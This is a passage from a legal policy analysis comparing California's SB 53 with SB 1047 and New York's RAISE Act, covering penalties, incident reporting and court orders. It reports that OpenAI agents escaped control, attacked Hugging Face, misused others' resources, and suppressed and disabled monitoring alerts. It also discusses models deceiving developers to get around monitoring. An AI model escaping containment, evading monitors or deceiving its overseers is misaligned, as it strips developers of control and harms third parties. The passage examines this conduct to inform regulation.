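- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe. The fourth kind of incident doesn't require an injury, but the model must have deceived the developer outside a test designed to produce that deception. An agent that escapes through a flaw in its test environment may not have deceived anyone.

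OpenAI later reported, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That sounds much more like getting around a developer's controls, but it would count only if the agents did it by deception and if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it met both conditions.

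The public cannot check whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report about any of these events, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, but only from 1 January 2027. So developers may have reported incidents under SB 53 without the public knowing.

OpenAI itself now wants California to close part of this gap. In August it asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack fairly well. It also asked for stronger protections against models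 that circumvent a company's internal security. Such a rule would cover what a model did to someone else's computers even if nobody was injured.

### Did OpenAI break its framework in July?

An event below the reporting threshold can still involve a breach of the company's own framework. At the "Critical" level, which is above "High", OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development can continue, not just before release. Some critics thought the July models had reached that level.

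Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode AI, who had worked on SB 1047, told Fortune (2026) that "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria for cybersecurity". He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the right safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion.

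If they are right, OpenAI may have had a duty to stop and add safeguards before the attack, and failing to do so would have violated SB 53. The promise is more specific than most because it ties a described capability to a step the company must take. But the state would have to show that the model had the capability and work out when the duty to act began. That duty could hardly begin before the company discovered the capability, unless its framework also required tests that would have revealed it. The Attorney General would therefore need OpenAI's internal test results, and he has had trouble getting answers from the company.

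### The lawsuit under older laws

California sued OpenAI under its older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. These allegations are close to two of the four things that SB 53 penalises, although "internal policies" is a broader term than a published framework. SB 53 could in principle enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute.

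The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing its models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company has also told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

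The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. The Attorney General wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The suit also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted only 80 violations by the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count far more under this law. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications, and the penalty came to about $302 million. If a judge treated each misleading statement to each customer as a violation, OpenAI could owe far more than the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

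OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

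The dispute over information may matter as much for SB 53 as the outcome of the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Attorney General's office still does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. This is one side's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If that account is accurate, the state struggled to get the facts about an attack that was already well known, and it would probably find it harder to learn that a developer had quietly skipped a week of testing.

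A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, is also demanding answers from OpenAI about the July breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. That inquiry does not depend on SB 53 either.

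## The safety powers the redesign gave up and the one it gained

SB 53 gives the Attorney General one remedy against a developer that breaks it, a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The final SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek court orders and damages, and would have imposed duties that SB 53 lacks. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its own safety plan before anyone is in danger.

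| Power or duty | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | None |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Lawful unless the developer's own framework forbids it |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None |
| Officer's statement | Yearly, to the Attorney General | None |
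| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Harm or imminent threat needed for a penalty | Yes | No |
| Court orders | For any violation | Only to protect employees who report dangers |
| Damages | Compensation and punitive damages | None |

The last column covers only SB 53 itself, not the older laws that it leaves in force.

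### What each missing power would have allowed

The largest loss is the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 1047, if the Attorney General had learned that a developer was about to release such a model, he could have asked a court to stop it. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model it knows is dangerous and still comply, as long as its framework doesn't forbid the release and it doesn't mislead anyone about the danger.

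The duty of care would have covered careless developers even if their models caused no harm. If a company did no testing and its model turned out to be harmless, the company would not have broken the ban, but the state could have asked a court to order it to start testing.

The final text of SB 1047 also required developers to have reasonable protections against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded hackers, before training began. Developers also had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to it, which would have helped investigate automated cyberattacks. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but there is no rule on traceability.

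SB 1047 required developers to build an off switch for their models and to write down when they would use it. The bill gave the state no switch of its own, but a company under a court order to take a model offline could not have answered that it had no means of doing so. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down a customer's training runs and models, which provided a second switch if the developer refused to act. Neither switch would have affected copies the public had already downloaded. Both would also have been little use against a runaway model that nobody had noticed, and California alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only from Hugging Face.

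Court orders would probably have been the state's most useful tool. A judge could have ordered a developer to run a missing test, add a safeguard or withdraw a model before any harm occurred. A company that disobeyed would have been in contempt of court, which can lead to further fines and even jail for the people responsible. The enacted text of SB 53 provides court orders only for employees who suffer retaliation, such as an engineer punished for reporting a dangerous release. To stop the release itself, the Attorney General has to seek an order under an older law, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

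SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover damages, including punitive damages, which California courts can award for malice, fraud or oppression. The bill didn't specify whose losses he could claim for, so courts would have had to decide. It set no cap on damages, and after an attack that cost $2 billion they could have been many times larger than the penalty. SB 53 leaves victims to sue under ordinary negligence law.

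SB 1047 also had two rules to stop developers from avoiding liability. It required courts to ignore the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would frustrate recovery. It also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. SB 53 has neither rule, though it counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large.

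The officer's statement and the audit would mostly have given the state information. California has since rebuilt part of the audit system by enacting SB 813 and AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

The state would also have heard about more incidents under SB 1047. A developer would have had to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of its weights or a critical failure of the company's controls. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, say California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

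### What a violation would cost

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, trains a successor called Larch 2 using $500 million of computing. SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been:

- first violation: 10% × $500 million = $50 million
- later violation: 30% × $500 million = $150 million

The bill valued the computing at average market prices for cloud services, so a developer with its own data centres could not have lowered the figure by showing that it paid less. Under SB 53 the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes, $50 million in just under two days and $150 million in five and a half days.

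But SB 1047's penalties required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm didn't have to be catastrophic, since the bill set no minimum for property damage, but skipping a test without causing harm would not normally have qualified. The Attorney General could have obtained an order requiring the company to run the test, plus his legal costs, and the company could then have complied and owed nothing more. A company might reasonably have skipped the test and waited to see whether anyone noticed. Under SB 53, a company that does this risks a penalty for the skipped test itself.

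The harm condition also changes how the two penalties compare as deterrents. Take a lapse that both laws cover, such as skipping a promised test. Assume that the state is equally likely to discover and prove it under either law and that the court imposes the maximum. If p is the probability that the lapse causes harm or an imminent threat, SB 1047's penalty is worth p × $50 million on average, and SB 53's is worth $1 million. They are equal when

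p = $1 million ÷ $50 million = 2%

SB 53's penalty is the greater threat for lapses with a smaller chance of causing harm, which probably include many lapses in testing and paperwork. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, with $100 million of computing, the two penalties are an equal threat when the chance of harm is 10 percent. SB 1047's penalty is a much stronger deterrent against lapses that are likely to hurt someone, which matter most.

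Neither penalty is much of a deterrent when a company has a lot to gain from a violation. Suppose the promised test would take a month and cost the company $40 million in lost sales. Under SB 53, the company would save $39 million by skipping the test, even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for that violation. Under SB 1047, the company would have expected to profit from skipping it unless it thought the chance of paying the full $50 million was above 80 percent. A judge could have removed that profit by ordering Larch 2 off the market until the company had done the test.

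### A weapons capability that the framework doesn't mention

A week before a company is due to release its model Larch 2, its chemists find that the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, giving far more help than public sources do. The company's framework discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks but not chemical weapons. The company releases the model anyway, with no new safeguards.

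Under SB 1047, the company would have broken at least two rules, because it failed to take reasonable care to install safeguards and released a model whose risk a court would very probably have found unreasonable. The gap in its written plan would have been no defence, and a court could have counted it against the company.

The Attorney General could have asked for an order to withdraw Larch 2. He could also have sought up to $50 million by arguing that public access to such a model is an imminent threat, although the company might have answered that it knew of nobody planning an attack. If the company was honest, he would have learned of the finding within 30 days of the release, because the officer's statement had to include the outcome of the pre-release assessment.

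The release itself probably doesn't violate SB 53. The transparency report has to summarise the risk assessments the company conducted under its framework, so the company can argue that the chemists' finding doesn't have to be included. The finding isn't a critical safety incident either, because nobody has used the model to hurt anyone.

The Attorney General would have two weaker arguments. The definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical weapons, so he could claim that a framework that omits them is not a "compliant document". If he won, the company would pay at most $1 million and add a few paragraphs to the framework, and Larch 2 would stay on the market. He could also claim that the company had misled the public, for example by announcing that the model had passed all its tests for catastrophic risk. This would be harder to argue if the company had said nothing on the subject, because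 the act prohibits misleading statements.

One of the chemists could still warn the state. SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. The Attorney General might therefore know about the danger but have no claim under SB 53 over the release, and would have to rely on public nuisance or another older law.

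Now suppose the framework contains this sentence:

> We will not release a model that gives an amateur substantial help with a chemical weapon.

SB 53 becomes much easier to use. The Attorney General needs the framework, the chemists' report and the release date. He can seek up to $1 million from the first day, without showing that the risk was unreasonable or that the threat was imminent.

SB 1047 would also have made the broken promise a violation, because a developer had to implement its protocol as written. That would have made it simpler for California to stop the company by obtaining an order withdrawing Larch 2. But the Attorney General could not have collected a penalty without harm or an imminent threat, so California might have been unable to penalise the company in the first weeks after the release. Under SB 53, it could impose a penalty in those weeks but might be unable to stop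 the company.

The company can also avoid the problem under SB 53 by deleting the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Deleting it would have achieved little under SB 1047, because the ban was in the statute itself.

### Was it a good trade?

The answer depends partly on what one compares SB 53 with. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the published-plan version as an expansion. It did expand the previous week's version, which dealt with a computing cluster and whistleblowers. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, however, the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no frontier safety law.

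Ziosi and colleagues defend the design as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. They call it "a critical first step" that more work should follow, and they want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the working group whose advice shaped the bill, so he is partly assessing his own recommendations. He has since moved to Anthropic.

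The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests or safeguards, and so is AEI's similar argument that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither argument works as well against the release ban, which didn't tell developers which techniques to use and applied only when a model's risk was unreasonable. If a company's own chemists have found that its model helps amateurs make nerve agents, the state doesn't need years of disclosures to know there is a problem.

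Critics focus on what the legislature removed. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that the legislature weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry and describes this as trading away safety and liability provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. This loss is serious because, without audits or officers' statements, the state depends heavily on insiders for information.

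The critics seem right about the ban and the court orders. Early penalties fixed a weakness in SB 1047, but the legislature could have added them without giving up the power to stop a dangerous release.

Other states have followed California's design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, citing bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. New York joined only after its legislature had passed a much stronger bill.

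### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The version it passed kept SB 1047's central requirements. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it had to install appropriate safeguards. "Deploy" included most use inside the company, except for development, evaluation and compliance with the law.

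New York's attorney general could have sought a court order, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no harm had occurred. These amounts are 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, the minimum computing cost for most models the bill covered. New York's penalties therefore matched SB 1047's for the cheapest of these models and were lower for expensive ones like Larch 2, but the state could have used them earlier. If the company had released Larch 2 under this version, it would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million and an order to withdraw the model, whatever its safety plan covered.

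The bill omitted some of SB 1047's other powers, including the shutdown capability, the officer's statement and damages. It also had no audit requirement, although California's privacy committee believed it had one when the committee added audits to SB 53. The committee may have been working from an earlier draft.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint resembles the objections to SB 1047's unclear wording and, like most of them, concerns compliance rather than constitutionality. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

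The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole text and replaced it with one based on SB 53.

| | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to install safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million each |
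| Harm needed for a penalty | No | No | No |
| Court orders | Yes | None in the act | Only to protect employees who report dangers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

New York gave up the same powers as California but gained less in return. The bill it passed in 2025 would already have let the state penalise a developer for failing to implement its safety plan, without proof of harm. This power was SB 53's main gain over SB 1047, and New York's 2025 bill set a maximum penalty ten times as high as SB 53's.

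The amended act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* stresses the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services. The office, instead of the attorney general, will receive developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It can also make rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication. This could let it close gaps without a new law, though a power to implement a disclosure act probably doesn't extend to banning a release.

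New York also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A promise to consider appropriate mitigations would be harder to defend under New York's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical despite this difference.

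A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

If Larch 2's developer releases the model in New York in 2027 with a framework that omits chemical weapons, the state will be in much the same position as California. Its best argument will be that the framework lacks the required detail, and it can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. It may also be less likely to hear about the danger, because the amended act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections of its own.
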